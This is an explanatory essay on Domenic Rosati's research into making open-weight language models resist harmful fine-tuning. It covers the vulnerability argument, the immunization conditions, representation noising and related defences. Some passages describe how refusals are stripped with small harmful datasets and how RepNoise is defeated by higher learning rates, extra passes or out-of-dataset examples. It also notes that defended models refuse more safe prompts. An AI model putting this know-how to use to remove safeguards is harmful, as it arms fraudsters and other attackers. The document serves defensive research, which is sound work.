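# Domenic Rosati on protecting open-weight AI models against harmful fine-tuning

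## Why open weights make harmful fine-tuning a central risk

Domenic Rosati is a doctoral student in computer science at Dalhousie University in Canada who works on machine learning safety. Since 2024, Rosati and various co-authors have mainly studied whether a developer can publish an AI model that other people cannot cheaply train to do harm.

The question arises because of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine what output it gives for an input. Developers find good values for them by training. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and computes a score, the loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the words that actually followed. The program then works out which way each weight would have to move for the loss to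 fall, and moves all of them a little way in that direction. One such step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the loss and ∇L for its slope. The symbol η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a very small learning rate the model barely learns. With a very large one it loses what it already knew.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to tasks such as legal drafting, or to a language with few speakers. Developers also use it for refusal training, in which the model learns from harmful requests paired with refusals, or from human judgements about which of two answers is better, until it tends to refuse such requests. Rosati calls this trained tendency "safety guards".

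Besides refusal training, a company that keeps its weights private can monitor use, filter inputs and outputs, ban users, repair failed safeguards and withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that a developer permanently loses these options on releasing the weights, and that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that hosting sites can take down a dangerous model. This stops many casual users, but motivated ones will find a copy elsewhere.

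### The argument

Rosati's conclusion is that a model is "fundamentally unsafe", however well it behaves in use, if people can easily strip out its safety guards. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call this the vulnerability argument. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Safety guards suppress a model's harmful abilities without removing them.
2. A little fine-tuning brings those abilities back.
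3. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot step in.
4. So a model that people can easily train to be unsafe is unsafe already, on the day of its release.

In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone fine-tunes a model to remove its safety guards or teach it a harmful task. Formally, the attacker has a dataset D of prompts X paired with harmful answers Y, and enough computing power for T training steps. The attacker looks for weights θₜ, with t ≤ T, that minimize the average loss L(M(X), Y) over D, where M is the model with those weights. This is the ordinary training objective. Someone who fine-tunes a model to take medical notes solves the same problem with different examples in D, so a defence cannot block training without also removing much of what makes open weights useful. Under this definition, the defender decides what counts as harmful, and attackers who can afford to train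 their own model from scratch are excluded.

In 2024 Rosati and co-authors illustrated the danger with a then-hypothetical Llama 4. In their scenario, Meta trains the model to match GPT-4's abilities, so it can pass for a person in long conversations and operate software tools. Worried about liability, Meta releases only a version with safety guards, under a licence that forbids criminal use. An attacker downloads it and removes the guards by fine-tuning it on a small number of phishing emails and text messages. The attacker then has a cheap agent that writes phishing messages, builds the fraudulent websites, collects the card numbers and charges the cards.

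The claim that guards only suppress harmful abilities rests on studies of models' internal workings, three of which Rosati and colleagues review. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that safety training of GPT2-medium, a small model, left its internal sources of toxic text in place and merely steered activity away from them. Jain and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around abilities that lie deeper in the network. Wei and colleagues (2024) identified the neurons that contributed to safe behaviour and found that removing as few as 1% of them could fully restore compliance with harmful requests. Freezing those neurons did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

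These were small or early models, but newer evidence comes from keeping harmful knowledge out of a model in the first place. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the original training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. We would expect this result if the problem lies in knowledge that the model still has.

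Within a few months in late 2023, several groups showed that a little fine-tuning is enough to remove the safeguards from a range of models. Yang and colleagues did this to eight models, using 100 question-and-answer pairs. Lermen and colleagues brought refusals in Llama 2 models close to zero for under $200. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless instruction-following examples weakened the safeguards, so a user can damage them by accident. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore treat preventing accidental misuse as a separate goal, easier than stopping a motivated attacker.

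People outside laboratories do this as well. In February 2024 Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and got 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the number of models there fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards at about 7,000 by November 2025. The searches differed, so comparing them wouldn't give a meaningful growth rate, but there is clearly demand. Much of it seems to be for fiction and erotic role-play. The 2024 search found no model built for fraud or other crime, but this is only weak evidence against the phishing story, since a fraudster has no reason to publish the tool.

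Keeping the weights private does not fully remove the risk of harmful fine-tuning. Thieves might steal them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Many companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, training their closed models on examples that customers send in. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack on OpenAI's service that used ten examples and cost less than $0.20, and concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the deeper weakness.

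A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can still step in, even though early services let some harmful training through, because it runs the training itself and can inspect the examples, check the outputs and delete the resulting model. A developer has no such control over weights that have been stolen or openly released. Rosati concentrates on defences built into the weights before release, partly because they would protect a model in all three situations.

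### Control symmetry

The programme began with a broader worry, which Rosati described in *Control Symmetry*, a forum post seeking collaborators for the 2024 AI Safety Camp. The post discussed a paper led by the Center for AI Safety on steering language models through their internal activations. The researchers had made a model less power-seeking and less immoral on a benchmark of text-based games, but the same technique, reversed, made it more so. Rosati used the term "control symmetry" for the degree to which a method for controlling an agent works equally well towards one end and its opposite.

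If most alignment methods are symmetric, then publishing a better one also gives a better tool to people who want misaligned models. The Hugging Face search later found that makers of toxic models had used the same preference-training methods that developers use to align theirs. Rosati proposed looking for asymmetric methods, which work for alignment but not for misalignment, and suggested starting with factual accuracy. Facts are consistent with one another, so a model that someone pushes towards falsehood has to handle more and more contradictions, and its general abilities might suffer. Rosati did not claim to know whether asymmetric control was possible in general, but thought the field should find out.

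A commenter doubted that asymmetric control exists, citing the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal. If the thesis is right, a method that can make an AI nice to humans can also make it nice to man-eating tigers. The commenter allowed for mild exceptions. For instance, language models learn from human writing, and most people who write are moderately well disposed towards other people, so training a model to be nice to humans might be a little easier. But insisting on asymmetry seemed to the commenter to make a hard problem much harder.

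The objection is strong against the hope for a technique that nobody could ever misuse, but it has less force against what Rosati attempted later. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how much training it takes to get from one set of weights to another. A developer might prepare a model so that harmful training takes ten thousand steps where harmless training takes a hundred. Rosati calls the wider aim of making it impossible, hard or expensive to train a model towards a chosen kind of behaviour training-time domain authorization (TTDA). The orthogonality thesis cannot settle whether the difference in training can be large, or whether it survives an attacker who knows about the defence.

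### Why single out fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to get around a model's safe behaviour. *Representation Noising*, a 2024 paper in which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues presented a defence, lists it alongside jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that somebody plants during training). People also misuse models without training them. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, and it requires no access to the weights.

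Rosati argues that a gap in one defence undermines the others. A defence against harmful fine-tuning is useless if easy jailbreaks remain, because nobody needs to fine-tune. Work on preventing jailbreaks is likewise useless if a hundred training examples can make the model harmful. Developers therefore need defence in depth, with protection against each kind of attack, so someone has to work on defences against harmful fine-tuning.

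This is right, but it implies that even a perfect defence against fine-tuning might add almost no safety on its own, because if a model still holds harmful knowledge, attackers can extract it in other ways. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, reported that methods involving no fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

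Rosati and co-authors assume that released models have decent safeguards to begin with, and that companies will soon stop publishing highly capable models without any. They acknowledged early on that this assumption was perhaps too strong, and it still looks too strong in 2026. When AISI tested recent open-weight models for hacking ability, safeguards hardly got in the way. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

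Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning can teach a model something new. A prompt can only draw on what the model already knows or what the attacker types in, whereas an attacker with the right data can train a mediocre phishing model into a good one. Blocking other attacks would therefore still leave fine-tuning available, and the attackers likely to use it are those with the most money and patience.

### How the risk stands now

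The word "fundamentally" in Rosati's conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They imply only that safety guards offer little protection against anyone willing to fine-tune the model. How dangerous that is depends on what the model can do without the guards. Bengio and colleagues make the same point when they say that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. They mention that OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the resulting models stayed below its threshold for high capability.

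The risk therefore depends a good deal on how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May. Most recently, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

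There are some reasons to doubt these numbers. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that the laboratories keep to themselves. An earlier forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests that published scores somewhat overstate how well open models perform. The lag in hacking, where misuse is a concern, also seems longer than the headline figure. AISI measured it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) estimated six to seven months in October.

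Even the longer estimates leave little time, and at least one open-weight model already seems capable enough to matter. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

A single release may add little risk when similar models are already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues call this added amount the marginal risk and think it is sensible to measure, but they warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. Rosati and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes.

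## What a defence must achieve, and what it could add to a release decision

Training-time domain authorization (TTDA) has a fairly exact definition. A domain is a set of behaviours, such as writing phishing emails, and a dataset D contains examples of it. The defender decides beforehand how low the loss on D, written L_D, may go before the model counts as dangerous. If we call that level c, the number of steps an attacker needs from starting weights θ₀ is

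T(θ₀) = the smallest t for which L_D(θₜ) < c

The defender looks for starting weights θ* that make T(θ*) as large as possible. Rosati assumes the defender has no access to the model once it is released or stolen, so any protection has to be in θ* itself.

Ordinary safeguards such as refusal training and output filters affect what a model does when somebody uses it, whereas TTDA concerns what it can learn from later fine-tuning. A model can refuse every phishing request on the day of its release and still have a T of only 100. TTDA does not specify which domains to forbid. Rosati regards that choice as a separate, basic alignment problem, but expects people to agree more easily about areas such as weapons development and fraud.

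Rosati does not present the idea as new, and credits above all *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University. They wanted to make a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do better to start from scratch. Their yardstick was an untrained network with random weights. If C is the computing cost of reaching some level of skill at the harmful task, the released model saves the attacker

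S = C(random weights) − C(released weights)

S is large for an ordinary model and zero or less for a perfect self-destructing model. The formula also implies that no defence of this kind can make an attack harder than training a new model from scratch, because an attacker who finds the released model useless can always do that instead.

Henderson and colleagues tested a parallel measure, which counts training examples instead of computing power. In the inner loop of their method, a program imitates an attacker by fine-tuning the model on a forbidden task for a few steps. In the outer loop, it adjusts the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective, while keeping the model good at a harmless task. They tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The harmless task was to identify the person's profession, and the forbidden one was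 to identify their gender. They had to replace all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained network learned the forbidden task from ten examples. Simulated attackers searched through 50 fine-tuning set-ups and did about as well as they would have with an untrained network. Sixteen inner-loop steps were enough to achieve this, although the attackers trained for up to 1,000. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one narrow classification task in a tiny model and doesn't show that the method could stop a large chatbot from learning fraud.

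### The four immunization conditions

A large T is not enough, because a file of random numbers also has a very large T but is useless as a model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore sets four conditions for a successful defence. In these conditions, Mₜ and M*ₜ are the ordinary and defended models after t steps of fine-tuning. The function f measures harmfulness, for example with the score from a program that detects toxic text, and φ is the highest score the defender will accept. The function g measures useful ability.

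**Resistance** comes in two strengths:

- strong: f(M*ₜ) ≤ φ for every t
- weak: f(M*ₜ) ≤ φ for every t up to some t_max, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget

Strong resistance would defeat an attacker with unlimited training steps. Rosati and colleagues suggested that cryptography might provide it, if nobody could change the weights without authorization. Weak resistance only makes the attack expensive, and it is probably the most that ordinary open weights allow. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues state in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

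How strict the standard is depends on φ. The stricter choice sets φ to the harmfulness of the guarded model before any attack. A looser one requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. Rosati and colleagues do not count meeting the looser standard as a real defence, though they think it is a useful early research goal.

**Stability** means that the defence leaves the model about as useful as before:

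g(M*₀, D_ref) ≈ g(M₀, D_ref)

where D_ref is a reference set of harmless tasks. This rules out a model that resists harmful training only because the defence has wrecked it. It also rules out one that resists by refusing everything. Such a model would get an excellent harmlessness score, so Rosati recommended measuring excessive refusal separately. The defended model should not become more biased or easier to jailbreak either.

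**Generalization** matters because the defender will almost never have the attacker's examples. Researchers should therefore build the defence with one set of harmful examples and attack it with another that doesn't overlap. To test generalization within a domain, they might use toxic text for both sets, while a test across domains might use toxic text for the defence and harmful questions and answers for the attack. An intermediate test is possible with BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers sorted by type of harm. Researchers can leave out animal abuse when they build the defence and then attack with those examples. A defence that blocks only the texts its builder collected fails this condition. How much protection to expect across very different domains is an open question.

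**Trainability** means that the defended model still learns harmless tasks at about the normal speed:

g(M*ₜ₁, D_ok) ≈ g(Mₜ₂, D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Here D_ok is a harmless dataset, and ε is the largest difference in training steps that the defender will tolerate. Rosati and colleagues make this condition optional, because a model that can learn nothing new is still protected, and requiring trainability might exclude promising methods. They still strongly want defences to meet it, because otherwise people who only wish to train a model on medical notes have a good reason to break the defence, and developers come under pressure to publish an undefended version. Tests of trainability should use tasks that the model does badly at first, because a model that already does well can look trainable even if it learned nothing during fine-tuning.

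A test of these conditions is only as reliable as the attacks it includes. Rosati and colleagues advise testers to try learning rates ranging from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, to use large datasets, and to design attacks with full knowledge of the defence. This is sensible because a real attacker can choose the learning rate and read the paper describing the defence.

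### How much is a delay worth?

In an invented example, an ordinary model crosses the harm threshold φ at step 100, and a defended version crosses it at step 10,000. If each step takes one second and costs one cent, the attack takes under two minutes and costs $1 on the ordinary model, compared with nearly three hours and $100 on the defended one.

The delay is very useful to a company that fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on customer-service transcripts, some of which happen to weaken its safety guards. The ordinary model might lose its guards early in the run, while the defended one would keep them to the end. The delay might also deter someone who is merely curious, but a gang of fraudsters would readily pay the $100. If the model were so big that each step cost $10, the same hundredfold delay would raise the bill from $1,000 to $100,000, which would deter many more people. The final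 bill therefore matters more than the ratio. Real bills may be low. Casper and colleagues warn that even when a model resists thousands of steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Data could add to the attacker's costs if training for longer requires many more examples. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is. We guess it is a small one for phishing, where examples are easy to find, and a larger one for specialized weapons work.

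A further problem is that only one attacker has to pay to remove a model's safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out that a professional team can do this and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. The relevant budget is therefore that of the richest attacker willing to share the modified model.

Rosati's experiments simulated attackers who made one pass through 10,000 examples, which costs very little compared with creating a model. A commenter on the forum where Rosati had introduced TTDA said that an open-source community that wanted to unlock models could have a budget of at least $1 million, and that China or a large terrorist group might have 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The commenter had thought about defending against attackers with budgets that large and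 saw no promising way to do it, even by making a model hard to fine-tune for any purpose.

Rosati conceded that the tested attacks were "baby" sized and not based on any particular budget. Rosati also agreed that these defences would not affect anyone who could afford to train a model from scratch, but thought they were still worth having against everyone else. Future models might cost billions of dollars to train, and governments might learn to trace such training runs by monitoring large concentrations of computing hardware (compute governance). Compute governance would then deal with attackers who train their own models, and a defence that made fine-tuning cost nearly as much as training from scratch would deal with the rest.

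This explains why a very strong defence would be valuable, but the reply doesn't really address the commenter's doubt that anyone could build one. For a model that cost $1 billion, the commenter's range for a state is $10 million to $100 million. Existing defences are nowhere near this. Casper and colleagues report that even the best tamper-resistant models withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers try to break them. Compute governance would also have a gap to cover, because a fine-tuning run a hundredth the size of the original training run is much harder to notice.

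By 2026 Rosati's position was closer to the critic's. Rosati and colleagues write that even a defence that forces attackers to use a substantial training budget deters only those with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons. In the same paper, they prove a limit on what a broad class of defences can do against attackers who know how those defences work.

### An alternative to licences and restricted access

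A developer who worries about misuse can attach a licence that forbids it, or limit who gets the weights. Henderson and colleagues found weaknesses in both. To enforce a licence, the developer has to identify the offender, who may live in a country that ignores such agreements. Limits on access fail when weights leak. Meta vetted the people who asked for its first Llama model, but someone still shared the weights on BitTorrent. Restricting one model also achieves little when an equally capable one is freely available.

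Rosati and colleagues present resistance to training as an alternative to licences and slower releases. Nobody would need to enforce a defence that is part of the weights. Henderson and colleagues also argued that if people regularly adapt open models for harm, regulators may restrict access, so a working defence could help keep open release legal.

Rosati hoped that governments might eventually require such defences. The developer of a model above a certain level of capability would need an independent certificate of resistance before publishing the weights or selling fine-tuning as a service. The immunization conditions would be the obvious basis for the test, but a certificate would have to state which attack budget and kinds of attack it covered. Nobody can yet certify resistance well. Casper and colleagues found no evaluation framework that covered the full range of ways to tamper with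 a model, and defences that survive some attacks often fail against others.

A requirement in one country would share a weakness with restricted access, because attackers could switch to an undefended model from elsewhere. Rosati's assumption that companies will soon stop releasing highly capable models without safety guards therefore matters a great deal. So far, there is little evidence that companies are taking even voluntary measures. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described testing the model under adversarial fine-tuning. They caution that developers may not report everything they do. However, a company with a working defence would have good reason to advertise it.

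*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of developers and jurisdictions, found no widely adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It recommended tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published a framework that restricts the open release of weights under certain conditions, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

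### Does restricting open weights miss the target?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that it does. The paper points out that fine-tuning services leave closed models exposed too. It also notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of these offer the chips that advanced AI needs. For most of the others, downloading weights is one of the few ways to have AI under their own control. If users could no longer download weights, the paper predicts, they would turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where auditors see less.

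The evidence for this is mostly indirect. For example, after the United States restricted chip exports, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. This case shows that determined buyers can get around controls, but it is weaker evidence of what a hospital or a small software firm would do if it could no longer download a model.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes governing the hardware. Chips would keep verifiable records of training runs and limit the computing power available to unverified ones, overseen by an international body similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This seems better suited to large training runs than to harmful fine-tuning, which can take minutes on equipment that people already own. The paper acknowledges that older hardware is a difficulty.

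Its diagnosis is rather favourable to TTDA. If the underlying problem is that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training in both open and closed models, then a defence against fine-tuning addresses it directly. The paper also identifies a gap in European law that such a defence might help to fill. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safety guards takes too little computing power to count as significant.

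### What developers should do before release

The most detailed current guidance for open-weight developers is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and so to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. They also ask developers to give auditors full access to the weights before release, estimate the marginal risk of the release, and simulate tampering, including malicious fine-tuning.

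The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving access to vetted researchers first. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, which has some value when a model can turn security fixes into attacks, but it does not change what anyone can do with the weights once they are published.

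In the European Union, the AI Act's code of practice also expects developers of the riskiest open models to run evaluations and adversarial tests and report serious incidents. As Tse and colleagues describe it, the code does not make a defence like Rosati's a condition of release, and neither does their own framework. They list tamper-resistant training as a possible measure but consider it hard to do robustly. They have more confidence in filtering hazardous material out of the original training data. Technical researchers at UK AISI similarly rate data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important measures, but say later research could change their minds.

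A defence could still affect a release decision in this scheme. If a model would be dangerous without its guards, and the defence withstood simulated attacks at a realistic budget, the developer would have grounds to move the model from yellow to green. If the defence failed, the developer would have to assess the model as though it had no guards.

Such defences would probably help most where filtering works badly. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields but does not give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They are unsure whether it can limit offensive hacking, which overlaps heavily with defensive security work. Fraud looks similar, because a developer can hardly remove everything that teaches a model to write a persuasive email. But this overlap between harmful and legitimate uses also makes Rosati's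 conditions hard to meet together, since a defence that blocks training on phishing emails may also block training on legitimate ones.

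## Representation noising beside Vaccine, Booster and TAR

Rosati and colleagues designed representation noising (RepNoise) to satisfy all four immunization conditions. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations or representations, and passes them to the next layer. The model predicts the next word from the last layer's activations. Safety guards seem to leave the activations for harmful text largely intact, and RepNoise is meant to make them useless before an attacker gets the weights.

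### How RepNoise works

The developer trains the model to minimize

L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

where α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

- ℓ_stability is the usual loss on harmless text. Keeping it low preserves the model's useful abilities.
- ℓ_noise is the distance between the model's activations on harmful text and Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve.
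- ℓ_ascent is the usual loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises it, which makes harmful answers less likely.

For each harmful question, the method needs both a harmful answer and a safe one, such as a refusal. Each training step computes ℓ_stability on the safe answers, then runs the harmful answers through the model and records the activations at every layer. For each layer, it measures how far the activations are from a fresh sample of noise (the noise term) and how well they predict the harmful answer (the ascent term). It then combines the three terms and adjusts the weights. The noise and ascent terms exclude the words of the question because the model must still recognize a harmful question to refuse it.

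Raising the loss on harmful answers is not enough, because a model can do this just by changing its last few layers so that they stop turning harmful activations into harmful words. The earlier layers still produce much the same activations, and a little fine-tuning lets the last layers turn them into harmful words again. When Rosati and colleagues trained a model without the noise term, the largest weight differences were in the last layers, and harmful text became less likely mostly towards the end of the network. With RepNoise, both changes spread fairly evenly across the layers.

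The noise term also has a justification from information theory. The mutual information I(A;B) is the amount that knowing A tells you about B. If X is the text, Z the activations and Y the output, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

because the model computes its output from the activations alone. Pushing the activations on harmful text towards pure noise lowers the right-hand side, and so limits how much the output can depend on the text. Rosati and colleagues argue further that this makes it less likely that training will ever arrive at a harmful model. That argument uses a simplified picture of training, which leaves out its randomness and another term that they admit might play a major role. It is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee resistance up to any particular attack budget.

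### The 2024 experiments

The main tests used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta. Rosati and colleagues attacked it by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. They then asked it new harmful questions, used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was harmful, and averaged these probabilities to get a harmfulness score. They ran the same attacks on a model protected by Vaccine, an earlier defence that trains a model to keep refusing despite disturbances to its activations.

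| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples at 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples at 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples at 8×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine, small disturbance | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Vaccine, large disturbance | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Vaccine and the version of representation noising without the noise term helped against the weakest attack but did almost nothing against the stronger ones. The noise term was also useless without the ascent term. In that case, the weakest attack brought harmfulness to 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

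In these tests the defender had trained on the same examples that the attacker used, which is the best case for a defence. Rosati and colleagues therefore also left whole categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, out of the defence training and then attacked with 1,000 examples from the missing category. The defended model never scored above 0.14, while the undefended one scored between 0.40 and 0.81. This is good evidence that RepNoise also protects against harmful examples that were not in its training data, at least within one dataset.

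The model also kept most of its abilities. Its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, fell from 0.46 to 0.45. But it became more hesitant, which MMLU does not measure. On prompts that sound dangerous but are safe, such as a question about the definition of a bomb, it complied fully 71% of the time, down from 88%.

The defended model could still be fine-tuned on harmless tasks. One task was to turn a description of a video game into structured data. Both the defended and undefended models improved from about 0.2 to 0.83 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The other tasks used material such as restaurant descriptions and weather reports. All of this material is very different from the harmful examples, so the tests don't cover hard cases where harmful and harmless text look alike, such as phishing and legitimate emails.

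RepNoise did slightly worse than no defence against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 52,000 harmless instruction-following examples and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The undefended model's score rose from 1.02 to 1.68, and the defended model's from 1.16 to 2.13. After training on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant, the undefended model reached 4.2 and the defended one 3.4. Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise defends against both kinds of training, which seems generous given the first result.

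### Does the defence go deep?

Rosati and colleagues believe that RepNoise works because it changes the whole network. To test this, they froze some of the model's 32 layers so that the defence could not change them, then attacked the resulting model. With layers 0 to 10 frozen, the defence failed against even the weakest attack, which reached 0.73. With layers 10 to 20 frozen, it withstood that attack (0.13) but failed against one using 10,000 examples (0.55). Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

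So the early layers have to change for the defence to work. Freezing only the last layer let the 10,000-example attack reach 0.67, which fits this conclusion less well. We would not read much into that result, since the method is so sensitive that a small change in set-up can ruin it for unrelated reasons. The same caution applies to the rest of the test, though the defence failed consistently across three attacks when the early layers were frozen.

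It is less clear that RepNoise removes harmful information. Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell whether a text was harmful from the model's activations alone. On an early version of RepNoise with different settings, the probe did significantly worse than on the original model. On the version that produced the main results, its accuracy fell by only 0.003 on average, which could easily be chance. This gives little support to the idea that this version works by erasing information, but doesn't rule it out, because a model can recognize that a text is harmful without being able to write one.

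### Failures in the same paper

The paper reports two ways to defeat RepNoise. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, training on 10,000 examples brought harmfulness back to 0.74. At 8×10⁻⁵, the highest rate in the main tests, two passes through the 10,000 examples were also enough. Both changes are easy for an attacker to make. Training at 8×10⁻⁴ and above ruined the model's writing, but at some lower rates the attack works and the model remains usable.

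The defender has a much harder time finding good settings. The main results came from a search over many combinations, and small departures from the best one badly weakened the defence. Doubling the defence's learning rate raised harmfulness after the strongest of the main attacks from 0.12 to 0.74, and making two passes through the defence data raised it to 0.78. The best weight for the noise term was 0.001, and harmfulness rose to 0.38 at 0.01 and to 0.75 at 0.0001.

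Even the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as the order of the examples, made a large difference. Two other seeds gave scores of 0.75 and 0.77, although elsewhere in the paper Rosati and colleagues describe one of them as giving a particularly robust defence. A developer could keep trying until a version passed the tests, but that version might have passed by luck.

RepNoise also failed when the attack used harmful questions from a different dataset than the defence. After an attack with 100 BeaverTails examples, a defended model had a harmfulness score of 0.06. When the 100 questions came from HEX-PHI, another collection of harmful questions, the score was 0.74. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the defence reduced it to 0.01. A defender can therefore fix such a gap, but must find it before releasing the model.

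A bigger change of domain could make matters worse. With a defence built on BeaverTails, a weak attack with toxic text reached 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues are not surprised by the lack of protection across domains and advise defenders to collect examples from every domain they want to block. That advice is reasonable for toxic text but harder to follow for a developer who can't foresee what harms people will want to train for.

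### Rehearsing the attack

Vaccine, Booster and TAR all simulate some effects of an attack while training the defended model. The simulation is crudest in Vaccine and most realistic in TAR.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, began with an observation about what harmful fine-tuning does to activations. They took a model with refusal training and fine-tuned it on partly harmful data. Its activations on the original refusal examples drifted, and they drifted further when more of the data was harmful. Huang, Hu and Liu suspected that this drift is why the model forgets to refuse. Vaccine therefore looks for weights w that solve

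min over w of [ max over ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of L(w, ε) ]

Here L is the loss on harmful questions paired with safe answers, ε is a disturbance added to the activations at every layer, and ρ limits the size of ε. Each training step has two passes. The first finds the disturbance that would most damage the model's refusals. The second adds that disturbance and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses. Vaccine never uses harmful answers, so its data are easier to collect than RepNoise's.

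In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful. Afterwards, 42.8% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 52.6% with ordinary refusal training. Accuracy on the harmless task fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. This is a real improvement, but a model that answers two in five harmful prompts harmfully is hardly safe. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the gap narrowed, with rates of 56.6% and 60.0%.

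In the same year Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, replaced the disturbance with a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. Booster minimizes

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w′)], with w′ = w − s·∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖

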